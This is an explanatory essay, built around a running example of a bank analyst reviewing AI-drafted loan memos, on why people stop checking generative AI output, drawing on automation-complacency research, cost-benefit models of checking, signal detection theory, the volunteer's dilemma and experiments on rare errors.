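# Why people stop checking AI output

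## What checking AI output involves, and three reasons people stop

Some of the text, code and summaries that generative AI tools write is wrong, so many companies promise that a person will review the output before anyone acts on it. This safeguard works only if reviewers keep checking, and four decades of research on people who supervise machines give some reason to doubt that they do.

Suppose an analyst at a bank reviews loan memos that an AI tool drafts from borrowers' accounts. After she approves a memo, her manager signs it, and then a compliance officer does. One memo gives the borrower's operating profit as 4.1 times its yearly interest bill, but the correct figure from the accounts is 1.4. The sentence containing the error is well written, and the next paragraph concludes that the company can carry more debt, which would be sensible if 4.1 were correct.

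Reading this memo through can turn up a typo, or a contradiction if the correct ratio appears on another page, but to find out that 4.1 is wrong, the analyst has to open the accounts and do the division. This is a *check*, which means comparing a piece of output with something independent of it, such as a source, a calculation or a test, to find out whether it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on how people handle false AI answers, defines verification in nearly the same way.

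Independence is the important part of the definition. Asking the tool whether it is sure only produces more text from the same source. Asking a different model is better, though two models with similar training material may well make the same mistake. Memory is harder to classify. An analyst who knows the borrower may question 4.1 without opening anything, in which case she is comparing the memo with a source that is independent but not very reliable.

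In everyday speech, people use "checking" to mean different things. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked people in the United States whether they check AI results, and how. Some described searching the web or opening the links the tool had supplied, and others described looking over the grammar and tone.

### Skipped checks and failed checks

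If the analyst approves the memo without opening the accounts, she has *skipped* a check that her employer expected her to make. If she looks up the figures in the accounts but misses the error and approves the memo, the check has *failed*. She may have read last year's column, been tired, or not known which profit figure belongs in the ratio.

A skipped check is a decision about effort, even if it has become a habit, whereas a failed check comes from a limit of attention or knowledge. If 100 memos contain one error each, an analyst who checks half of them and finds the error in 90% of those catches 45 errors. A colleague who checks all 100 but finds only 45 errors has the same detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. Persuading the analyst to check every memo could double her catch to 90, but the colleague already checks every memo and needs training,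 rest, or a better way of comparing the memos with the accounts.

Researchers often cannot tell these two people apart. Blanchard and colleagues separate attempted from successful verification, and both from reliance, which is whether the answer affects what the user decides. Only six of the eighteen studies they tabulate examine verification, and most of the others record just whether people relied on the AI. Those studies can show that errors got through, but not whether anyone looked for them.

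A habit of checking does not guarantee skill at it either. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer reported getting better at evaluating its accuracy. One student went to authoritative sources for data and citations but had limited confidence in the result. These self-reports do not measure how many errors the students missed, but they suggest that checking output is different from being able to judge it.

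### Where the ideas come from

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. They use the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to judge whether it is working properly.

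Bainbridge thought this was nearly impossible. Vigilance studies had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plant managers sometimes made operators log the readings to force them to pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. So a completed log or a signature, including the three signatures on the loan memo, is weak evidence that anyone checked the contents against anything.

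Later researchers distinguished *automation complacency* from *automation bias*. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has been reliable, so that its failures go unnoticed. Automation bias is giving a machine's advice more weight than the other available evidence warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews research on both and explains them through attention. It concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On that account, an analyst who only reviews memos is less likely to become complacent than one who also has her own deals to close.

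In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the terms by saying that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. The 4.1 in the memo is wrong advice, so if the analyst has worked out 1.4 herself and still defers to the memo, she is showing automation bias. Suppose the memo also omits a loan guarantee that the borrower discloses in a note to its accounts. Nothing in the memo would prompt her to look for the guarantee, so she will find the omission only if she still reads the accounts herself. If she has stopped reading them because a run of memos was good, she is showing complacency.

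### How generated text differs from an alarm or an autopilot

Findings from cockpits and control rooms do not apply directly to checking memos. A memo is easier to check in one respect, because the analyst can take as long as her schedule allows, while a plant operator has to catch a fault as it happens. The half-hour limit on watching a display therefore applies only loosely to the analyst.

The other differences make her job harder. Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and generated text generally does not. An alarm panel lights up when a reading leaves its range, but a drafting tool presents a wrong ratio in the same font and tone as the right ones. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and false answers can both be fluent, confident and coherent. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that because a language model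 produces a series of likely next tokens (fragments of text), its faulty code tends to look plausible too.

Another reason people stop checking is the time and effort it takes. A pilot can compare an autopilot's altitude with another instrument at a glance, but checking every figure and claim in a memo may take about as long as writing it. The problem is not entirely new. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. This may be the normal case with generated text. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports interviews with long-term users of language models, who described taking an answer and then going "somewhere else to verify it", so the promised efficiency came only after the work of checking. Some stopped using the tool for particular tasks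 because of the trouble it caused.

Some evidence suggests that the older theory still applies. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared kinds of supporting information that might help people judge AI-generated answers. People who had support from a language model were worse at detecting errors. The researchers drew their explanation from the automation literature, which distinguishes automating information gathering, which often helps people, from automating the decision, which tends to disengage them from the task. They made this interpretation after seeing the result, but it fits the loan memo well enough, since the tool has both collected the figures and drawn the conclusion.

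### Three explanations

The three usual explanations for why people stop checking AI output are separate claims, and any one could be false while the other two are true. People who write about the subject tend to present them as a single explanation.

The rare-errors explanation is that people check less after finding few errors. The analyst opens the accounts for her first thirty memos, finds nothing wrong, and stops opening them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that people will give up fact-checking altogether once AI is accurate enough often enough. A few of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they checked at first, but came to trust the tool and now feel less need to. Rarity might also affect people who never stop checking, if they look at each memo but miss the one error among hundreds. An experiment that varied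 only the share of faulty outputs would count against the explanation if reviewers checked just as often, and found the same proportion of the errors, when faults were rare as when they were common. The comparison has to use proportions because fewer errors will usually get through when there are fewer to begin with, however carefully people check. Evidence that newcomers to a tool check as little as long-time users would also count against the explanation, since newcomers have had no chance to learn that errors are rare. Some of the survey answers do point that way, because some respondents said they never check since the tool draws on the whole internet, which they could believe without having seen a run of good results.

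The missing-rough-edges explanation is that AI output can contain errors without the visible flaws that would prompt a reviewer to check. A hurried or confused human author often leaves traces, such as a garbled sentence or a misaligned table, and an experienced reviewer slows down on seeing them. AI output has *polish*, meaning correct grammar, clean formatting and professional wording, whatever the quality of the content. Stein writes in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review." (Stein credits AI tools as co-authors of the essay, which is best read as argument.) The worry is greatest for reviewers who check only when something prompts them. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, about 11% of the people who answered the question on checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. The researchers warn that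 such users may skip verification exactly when the errors are hard to spot.

Researchers can easily test this explanation by giving reviewers the same flaws in a rough draft and a polished one and comparing how many they find in each. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes a test of this kind, which the software company Atlassian ran with 903 knowledge workers and a draft proposal containing two fundamental flaws. If polish made no difference in such tests, that would cast serious doubt on the explanation. The explanation would also need amending if polish misled reviewers who compare every claim with its source, because they don't rely on a draft's roughness to decide when to check.

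According to the layered-review explanation, each reviewer checks less because there are other reviewers. The analyst knows that a manager and a compliance officer will see the memo after her, and they know she has already seen it. All three sign it without opening the accounts. Bainbridge touched on this when she wrote that people who share work with a computer without knowing which tasks it is handling have the same problems as human teams without clearly assigned responsibilities.

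Assuming that someone else has done their part is often reasonable, at least until the work changes. Rachel Andrew, in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship* (2026), writes that writers who turn experts' drafts into technical tutorials could once assume that, apart from obvious typos, the expert had the subject right. Now they increasingly receive drafts that look polished but contain inaccuracies, sometimes because the expert ran the text through an AI tool and missed that it had altered the code or the meaning. Her account involves both the lack of rough edges that would signal a problem and the reliance on someone else's work. That mix is probably typical of real workplaces, and it is one reason why cases from them rarely settle which explanation is right.

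The layered explanation would be wrong if people who know they are the only reviewer check no more than people who know others will review after them. A fair test has to give both groups the same number of errors. In a real chain, the compliance officer sees memos that two people have already corrected, so he might miss errors because they are rare, not because he trusts his colleagues. Axios reports research in which service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. This hints at the opposite mechanism, since as far as those workers could tell, there was no later reviewer to rely on.

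### Rival explanations

People also stop checking for reasons that have little to do with rarity, polish or layers, so any evidence for those three has to be weighed against more ordinary explanations.

The most obvious reason is lack of time. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of knowledge workers, found that generative AI shifts critical thinking towards verifying information. Respondents also named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically at work. An analyst whose employer doubled her quota of memos when the tool arrived may skip checks that she believes are worth making. An observer might think she skips them because errors are rare, but she would skip them even with a tool she knew to be bad, and she would resume them if her manager cut the quota. In a milder version, some respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues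 had time to check but felt that spending it that way would defeat the purpose of using AI.

Lack of expertise mostly produces failed checks. A reviewer who does not know what a sound loan memo contains can spend all afternoon comparing one with the accounts and still miss the guarantee. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) cites research in which people's evaluation of AI output depended heavily on whether they knew the subject well enough to judge it. Expertise may also fade. The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill to oversee a system by practising the work the system now does for them, and gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none. This is plausible, though the article offers little direct evidence. If it is right, an analyst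 could catch a smaller share of errors over the years while checking every memo as diligently as on her first day, and an observer might easily mistake the decline for complacency.

The remaining explanation is that the reviewer is right not to check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that decisions to verify appear to depend on how relevant the output is and what could follow from a mistake. Some respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues used AI mainly for entertainment and saw no need to verify any of it. Even Stein, who is worried about unchecked output, grants that checking less can be efficient, since verifying an answer can easily take longer than generating it. A check is worth making only when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes, so an analyst who approves a memo on the office coffee contract without checking it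 may be using her time well. The same habit is harder to justify when the memo concerns a loan, or in legal work, where courts have sanctioned lawyers over invented citations in AI-generated filings. A low rate of checking is therefore not evidence of a problem unless one knows what the output was for.

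## When a check is worth making: models of one reviewer and of several

The analyst can work out whether opening the accounts is worthwhile if she can estimate four quantities: the error rate p, her detection rate d, the loss L from an error that gets through, and the cost c of a check. A check prevents a loss only if the memo contains an error and she finds it, so on average it saves p × d × L. Checking is worthwhile when that saving exceeds c, which happens when the error rate is above the threshold p* = c/(dL).

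Suppose a check takes $30 of her time and she finds 80% of errors. An error that gets through costs the bank $2,000 on average, since many wrong figures would not have changed the lending decision. Then p* is $30 divided by $1,600 (80% of $2,000), or 1.875%. She should check every memo if the error rate is above that figure and none if it is below.

A more accurate tool can therefore leave more errors in the bank's files. Just above the threshold, she misses a fifth of the errors, so the uncaught error rate is about 0.375%. Just below it, she checks nothing, and the uncaught error rate is about 1.875%. If the bank buys a slightly better tool and the error rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, she stops checking and the uncaught error rate rises from 0.4% to 1.8%, which means four and a half times as many wrong memos. With nobody checking, the tool's error rate would have to fall to 0.4% for the files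 to be as clean as before.

On these numbers, the bank is better off without the check, though dropping it may look like a failure of oversight. At a 2% error rate with checking, each memo costs the bank $38, of which $30 is the check and $8 is the errors the analyst misses. At a 1.8% error rate with no checking, each memo costs $36. But more memos are wrong, and that is all a borrower or a regulator sees, because they don't pay for the analyst's time.

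In real offices, checking would usually decline gradually over a range of error rates rather than stop abruptly at one, because analysts work at different speeds and some memos matter more than others. Within that range, improving the tool can still increase the number of errors that get through.

### What moves the threshold

So far the analyst has treated the bank's money as her own. Suppose instead that she bears only a tenth of the loss, through a poor appraisal or an awkward meeting, but the whole cost of the half hour. Her personal threshold is then ten times higher, at 18.75%. With an error rate of 5%, a check saves the bank $80 on average but saves her only $8, so she skips a check that the bank would have paid for. Her threshold depends on her share of the loss relative to her share of the cost. If the bank gave her paid time for checking, so that she bore only a tenth of the cost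 as well, her threshold would return to 1.875%.

As volume grows, more wrong memos can get through. Checking 100 memos a month at an error rate of 2% leaves 0.4 wrong ones, while 1,000 unchecked memos at 1.8% include 18. A larger quota also makes the reviewer's time scarcer. If half an hour of checking now displaces work worth $60, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile doubles to 3.75%. Time pressure raises c and rarer errors lower p, so both make a check less worthwhile under the same formula.

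A larger volume of output can also make a check more valuable. If the tool misreads the same column in every set of accounts, an analyst who catches the fault once can have it corrected in a thousand memos. The formula treats each error as separate, so it undervalues checks that uncover a repeated fault.

The formula also assumes that she knows p, but in practice she has to infer it from the errors she finds. At a true error rate of 3%, well above the threshold, an analyst who catches 80% of errors still has a 48% chance of finding no errors in her first thirty memos. If she then stops checking, she gets no more evidence, so she won't discover that she was lucky or that the vendor has since made the model worse.

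The same arithmetic applies to polish. Suppose one memo in five looks rough, and 7% of the rough memos contain an error, against 0.5% of the smooth ones. The overall error rate is 1.8%. An analyst who checks only the rough memos spends $6 per memo on average and brings the uncaught error rate down to 0.68%. If the tool then tidies every memo without correcting anything, they all look alike. The 1.8% error rate is below the threshold for checking, so she checks none, and the uncaught error rate is 1.8%. The tool makes as many errors as before, but she can no longer use a memo's appearance to decide whether to check it.

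### Dell'Acqua's model of falling asleep at the wheel

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) builds a formal model of a recruiter whose suspicion varies from case to case, then tests the idea on 181 recruiters. Each candidate is either good or bad. A machine gives the recruiter a signal s between 0 and 1, where high values point to a good candidate. The signal's precision is a number a. Its density is a·s^(a−1) if the candidate is good and a·(1−s)^(a−1) if the candidate is bad. At a = 1 both densities are flat and the signal carries no information. As a grows without limit, the signal identifies every candidate correctly.

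The recruiter combines the signal with the share of good candidates in the pool to get a posterior, the probability that this candidate is good given the signal. She can then follow the machine, or make an effort that reveals the truth for certain but reduces her payoff by C, which is between 0 and ½. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so making the effort yields 1 − C. Following the machine yields an expected payoff equal to the posterior if she hires and one minus the posterior if she rejects. She therefore makes the effort only when the posterior is between C and 1 − C, and follows the machine when the posterior is closer to 0 or 1.

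A more precise machine gives more extreme posteriors, so it is more reliable in the cases the reviewer leaves to it, but she also leaves it more cases. Dell'Acqua's central theorem is that the extra delegation can outweigh the gain in reliability, so that joint accuracy falls as the machine improves. Accuracy is perfect when the machine's signal is useless, because the reviewer investigates every case, and also when the signal is flawless. In between, she sometimes trusts the machine when it is confident but wrong.

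The theorem does not give the size of the dip, but the model is simple enough that we can calculate it. The table assumes that C = 0.2 and that half the candidates in the pool are good. In the last column, effort finds the right answer 90% of the time instead of always.

| Precision a | Machine alone is right | Cases she investigates (perfect effort) | Joint accuracy, perfect effort | Joint accuracy, effort 90% accurate |
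|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 97.9% |

With perfect effort, even a machine that is 97% accurate leaves the pair doing worse than the recruiter did alone. This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort always yields the truth, because a person who is never wrong can only lose by listening to anyone else. Dell’Acqua acknowledges making the assumption for simplicity and notes that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped, not U-shaped. The last column shows this pattern. Accuracy starts at 90%, dips by about four points, and is above 90% by the time the machine alone is right 87.5% of the time. With imperfect effort, then, the paradox holds only for a machine of middling quality, and a pair with a good enough machine does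 better than the person alone.

The assumption matters even more for his second theorem, that people who underrate the machine make better joint decisions. This holds in the model because distrust leads people to put in effort, and those who do are always right. But if the recruiter is right on 90% of such cases and overrules a machine that is right on 95% of them, her distrust lowers accuracy. He notes that his set-up rules this out.

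In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer some evidence on how people behave when their effort is fallible. They paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, showed them an AI's probability that each was true, and measured how accurate they were at each probability. Under Dell'Acqua's model, accuracy would be high at middling probabilities, where people investigate, and would drop suddenly where the AI becomes confident enough for them to stop. The curve they estimated has no such hump, and its shape implies that sharper AI information raises accuracy on average. Participants did put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too weak to outweigh the better information. They still did worse in those cases than if they had followed the AI, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much.

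This is evidence against a large dip in one short, well-defined task, but it is weaker evidence about an analyst in her second year with the same tool, who has had time to form habits and sees no probability. Without a visible signal, her posterior is much the same for every memo, and Dell'Acqua's model reduces to the simple threshold. His model also starts from a recruiter who investigates everyone when the signal is useless, which requires a pool with a fair number of both good and bad candidates. If 98% of memos are correct, a reviewer with no signal who finds checking burdensome enough would instead approve them all.

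The recruiter in the model makes no mistake by her own standards. Her payoff net of effort rises with the machine's precision, from 0.80 in the first row of the table to 0.84 at a = 2 and 0.91 at a = 3. Accuracy falls because she gives up some of it to save time. Her employer may dislike that trade, but telling her to be less complacent would not address it.

### Looking every time and still missing errors

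Both models so far explain why people skip checks. Signal detection theory, which describes how people detect faint signals, explains why a reviewer who checks everything may still miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

Suppose the analyst does open the accounts and finds two profit figures, one before and one after a restructuring charge. The memo's ratio matches one of them, but she suspects it's the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an error after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, p/(1−p), multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is with an error as without one. An error is more likely than not only if that multiplier exceeds (1−p)/p. When half of all memos contain an error, any evidence that favours an error is enough. When 10% do, the evidence must be more than 9 times as likely with an error as without one. At 2% the threshold is 49, and at 0.1%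 it is 999.

So an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence and knows the error rate, would report a discrepancy when 10% of memos are faulty but dismiss the same discrepancy when 2% are, even though she looks just as hard in both cases. Suppose the strength of suspicion follows a bell curve for correct memos and another of the same width for faulty ones, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible then catches 89% of errors when half the memos are faulty, 64% when 10% are, and 38% when 2% are.

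That rule treats a missed error and a needless query as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a miss costs $2,000 and querying a correct figure costs $100, the evidence required at a 2% error rate falls from 49 to about 2.5, and the same observer catches 81% of errors. About three in four of her queries then concern correct figures. An analyst who hates sending the loan team needless queries may in effect weigh a query as heavily as a miss, which puts her detection rate back at 38%. At that rate a check saves only $15 on average, half of what it costs. Her reluctance to query figures therefore makes checking them not worthwhile, even though the error rate is above the original threshold.

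People also have to estimate the error rate, and underestimating it can make them miss more errors. If 2% of memos are faulty and a reviewer catches 38% of those, she finds an error in about 0.8% of memos. If she takes 0.8% for the true error rate, she demands still stronger evidence, and her detection rate drops to about 24%.

This account fits some errors much better than others. Once she has done the division and got 1.4, she needs no fine judgement to see that the ratio of 4.1 is wrong, because the evidence is overwhelming at any plausible error rate. The criterion matters for less clear errors, such as a summary that slants its source or a forecast that seems a little high. It might also operate earlier, when a reader slightly doubts a sentence and decides whether to stop and check it. If so, what feels to her like careful reading would include many small decisions not to check, and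 it would be hard to tell a failed check from a skipped one.

### Adding reviewers

The usual response to a fallible reviewer is to add a second and a third. If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of errors get past all three.

If each of the three reviewers relaxes because the others are there, and catches only 40% of errors, together they miss 21.6%. One diligent reviewer misses 20%, so the bank is paying three people for a slightly worse result. But three reviewers still beat one as long as each catches more than about 41.5% of errors, roughly half of what they would catch alone. Evidence that people check somewhat less carefully in groups would therefore not be enough to show that adding reviewers makes the result worse.

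Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because all three reviewers open the same out-of-date copy of the accounts. Each still catches 80% of errors overall, which means about 89% of the visible ones. Together they miss about 10.1% of errors, more than twelve times what they would miss if their misses were independent. Two reviewers would have missed 11.1%, so the third reduces the figure by only one percentage point, and adding more could not bring it below 10%, however diligent they were. To do better, the bank needs a reviewer who looks at something different, such as the borrower's filed accounts.

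Some relaxation is also sensible. At an error rate of 5%, the first check saves $80 on average, well above its $30 cost. If the analyst has made that check, only 1% of the memos she passes on contain an error. A second check would then save $16 on average, less than it costs, so the bank would want the manager to skip it. Skipping becomes a problem when he does not know whether the analyst has checked, or when she skips her own check because she expects him to make one.

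### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this problem as a game. One person's action is enough to benefit a whole group, but whoever acts ends up worse off than the others, so each would prefer that someone else did it. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) gives the example of a panel of experts who all want a good decision but can leave the careful reading to a more hardworking colleague.

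Each of n reviewers gains b if at least one of them checks, and anyone who checks gives up c. If each reviewer skips with probability g, the chance that all the others skip is g^(n−1). A reviewer who checks gets b − c for certain. One who skips gets b unless everyone else also skips, which is worth b(1 − g^(n−1)) on average. Reviewers will mix between checking and skipping only when the two are worth the same, which happens when g^(n−1) = c/b. Each reviewer then skips with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody checks is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

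At an error rate of 6.25%, the bank's expected saving from a check is $100. If every reviewer values the full saving and a second check adds nothing, c/b, the ratio of a check's cost to its benefit, is 0.3. An analyst working alone always checks. With two reviewers, each skips 30% of the time, and 9% of memos go unchecked. With three, each skips about 55% of the time, and 16% go unchecked. In *The volunteer’s dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, a paper on animals that call out when they see a predator, Archetti (2009) uses the same ratio and gets 26% for a group of ten and 29% for a group of fifty, with the figure rising toward a limit of 30% as the group grows.

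Every reviewer in this version cares about the bank's losses. Giving reviewers a larger share of L would raise b and make unchecked memos rarer, but it would not remove the problem. Diekmann also points out that each reviewer gets b − c on average, the same as if she always checked whatever her colleagues did, so the reviewers gain nothing from being able to share the work.

The reviewers have a coordination problem, which is easy to solve in theory. If they can talk, they can agree on who checks, and Archetti notes that when a group of n takes turns, each member has to do the work only one time in n. Reviewing in sequence can also help. If the last reviewer can see that no one has opened the accounts, he will open them himself. But if he sees only two signatures, he has to guess what the others did, as in the original game.

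In laboratory experiments, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups less often end up with no volunteer at all, which contradicts the theory's best-known prediction. Guha explains such findings by supposing that some people plan for the worst case and therefore always act, so a large enough group will include at least one of them.

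*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) found people who behave in roughly that way, though for a different reason. Subjects could give up $1 or $4 to help a group member who had missed out on a $10 bonus, and only one donor was needed. Between 15% and 36% volunteered as soon as they could, which the researchers read as a preference for being the one who helps. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the donor got public recognition, and lowest when it cost $4 and the donor was anonymous.

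These results are less reassuring for a chain of three signatures than for a crowd. If 15% of people always volunteer, a group of three chosen at random has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and if 36% do, the chance is still 26%. *Yes, I’ll do it*, an experiment with groups of 3 to about 100, found that a high cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. Checking a memo properly takes a lot of effort and nobody sees it done, so the conditions resemble the least favourable ones in these experiments. But a reviewer has been given the job, and a sense of duty may matter more than these conditions.

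### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument that extra layers can do harm. After the attacks of September 2001, officials and experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

He gave three routes. First, guards may shirk because they count on one another. Second, an added component may introduce a fault that disables everything, which engineers call a common-mode error. A second aircraft engine protects against the failure of the first, but each additional engine can also catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, an added guard may be working for the terrorists. The third route is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks.

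All three have counterparts at the bank. Shirking is the relaxation already described. A reviewer with permission to edit can introduce an error into a correct memo, and nobody reviews the last person's edits. Overcompensation would occur if management doubled the quota because three people sign everything.

Whether these effects matter depends on their size, and Sagan assumed sizes for illustration. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published alongside Sagan's article, Bunn (2004) describes the shirking model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that six guards are 0% effective. If the guards' chances of success are independent, two of them are 84% effective together, three 83%, four 76% and five 56%. Even under this harsh assumption, a team does worse than a lone guard only when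 it has five or more guards.

When Bunn instead assumed that each added guard multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.85, the collapse disappeared. With a multiplier of 0.95, the team soon becomes almost perfectly effective and stays that way well beyond any plausible size. He observed that no public data showed which curve is right, and that extra staff can improve individual performance, for example by making a two-person rule possible. He also noted that Sagan had given a warning without recommending against hiring more guards. Bunn proposed measuring the effect in staged attacks. Measurement would also be a better guide for document review than any of these curves.

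*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three routes. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, shirking both wasted resources and made those errors worse, and overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. Because the simulation assumes that Sagan's mechanisms exist, it can show which would be enough to cause harm, but not how strong they are in any real organisation.

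Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the rate at which monitors relax instead of assuming it. Each monitor chooses a probability of missing an error, weighing the effort of being careful against a punishment that everyone receives if the system fails. As the team grows, each member chooses a higher probability. Whether the team as a whole misses more errors depends on how the required effort rises as a monitor tries to miss fewer.

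Suppose every further ten minutes of checking halves the chance that a reviewer misses an error. Extra reviewers then change nothing, because together they do exactly as much checking as one would have done alone. Splitting the work among fresh people helps if returns diminish faster than that, so that a tired reviewer gets little from his second hour. It does harm if each reviewer has to spend an hour understanding the borrower before he can spot anything, because each stops before reaching that point. On this reasoning, extra layers of review are better suited to lists of figures that anyone can compare with the accounts than to long arguments that take time to understand.

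### Who gains from a skipped check

At an error rate of 1%, checking one of these memos saves $16 and costs $30, so the bank and the analyst should both be content to skip the check. More errors will get through than if she had checked, and an outsider who finds one may call her negligent, but checking everything would cost more than it saved. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a fact-checking task, in which the best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. They estimated that after an upgrade from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, human involvement would add almost nothing to accuracy. The bank should be slower to draw that conclusion, because its tool does not mark which claims are uncertain.

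If the analyst spends the whole half hour herself but bears only a tenth of the loss, skipping the check at 5% is rational for her but not for her employer. Conversely, an analyst who expects to be dismissed over any error will check line by line even a low-stakes memo, such as one on the office coffee contract, when her employer would much prefer that she spent the time on other work.

Sometimes skipping a check serves nobody, usually because the person who skips it is wrong about the facts. The analyst who stopped after thirty lucky memos is one case. The compliance officer who relies on an earlier signature may be another. If 5% of memos contain an error before any check, and a real check catches 80% of errors, he is right to skip his own check when at least 78% of signed memos have had a real one, because fewer than 1.875% of the memos that reach him then contain an error. If only half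 have had one, 3% contain an error. A $30 check would then save $48 on average, and if he cares about the bank's loss as much as his own time, he would check if he knew how few had been checked.

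## Experiments on rare errors

The models predict that as errors become rarer, reviewers will check less often or find a smaller share of the errors. Experimenters can test both predictions because they decide how many errors go into the work and know where each one is. But rare errors are expensive to study. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer sees about one error in every 50 memos. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred errors, or 5,000 memos. At half an hour and $30 per memo, the reviews would take 2,500 hours and cost $150,000. Most experimenters have therefore chosen tasks that take seconds or settled for fairly common errors.

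### Watching an automated system

The standard demonstration of complacency is a flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to catch any faults the routine missed. For some people, the share it missed stayed the same through four half-hour sessions, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant miss rate were catching far fewer of the missed faults than people with the changing rate. When people had only the gauges to watch, they did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

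Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail what appears to be an early version of this work, with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability, leaving two for the person, and nine (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving seven. After the fourth block, people whose routine alternated between the two levels found more than 80% of the leftover faults, while detection stayed low in the group whose routine had constant reliability.

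Within the constant group, however, it made no significant difference whether the routine missed two faults in sixteen (12.5%) or seven (44%). The researchers call this somewhat surprising, and it fits poorly with the rare-errors explanation. People seem to have been about as inattentive at either failure rate, so it apparently mattered more that the rate was constant than that it was low. With so few people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of rarity. But its result is about constancy, so it does not prove that reliable tools make people careless.

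The set-up also encouraged people to neglect the gauges. The researchers told them to focus on the other two tasks because the gauges were automated, although they added that the routine was not completely reliable. A fault that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds, so missing one had no lasting consequence in the simulator. The bank analyst is in a similar position if she never hears about the wrong memos she approved. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but never caught up with the others, so some of the inattention persisted without the automation.

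Even the more reliable routine left a fault for the person every five minutes on average. Two later studies made faults rarer. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail just once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if they were busy with other tasks, or if it came late in the session rather than early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised reliability much closer to perfect. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well.

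Both results fit the rare-errors explanation better than the 1992 data do, but they also show the limits of testing each person with a single failure. Each person either notices the failure or misses it, so the detection rate is the share of people who notice. A person may also miss a late failure because she is tired, regardless of what she has come to believe about the system.

### Searching for rare targets

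Visual search experiments avoid the problem of small numbers because judging an image takes only a second or two, so each person can judge many. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. This rise in the share of targets missed when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. The number of misses still fell, from 35 per thousand images when half contained a tool to three per thousand when 1% did.

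Everyone in the experiment looked at every image, so these all appear to be failed checks. Whether they are depends on the cause, which researchers have disputed.

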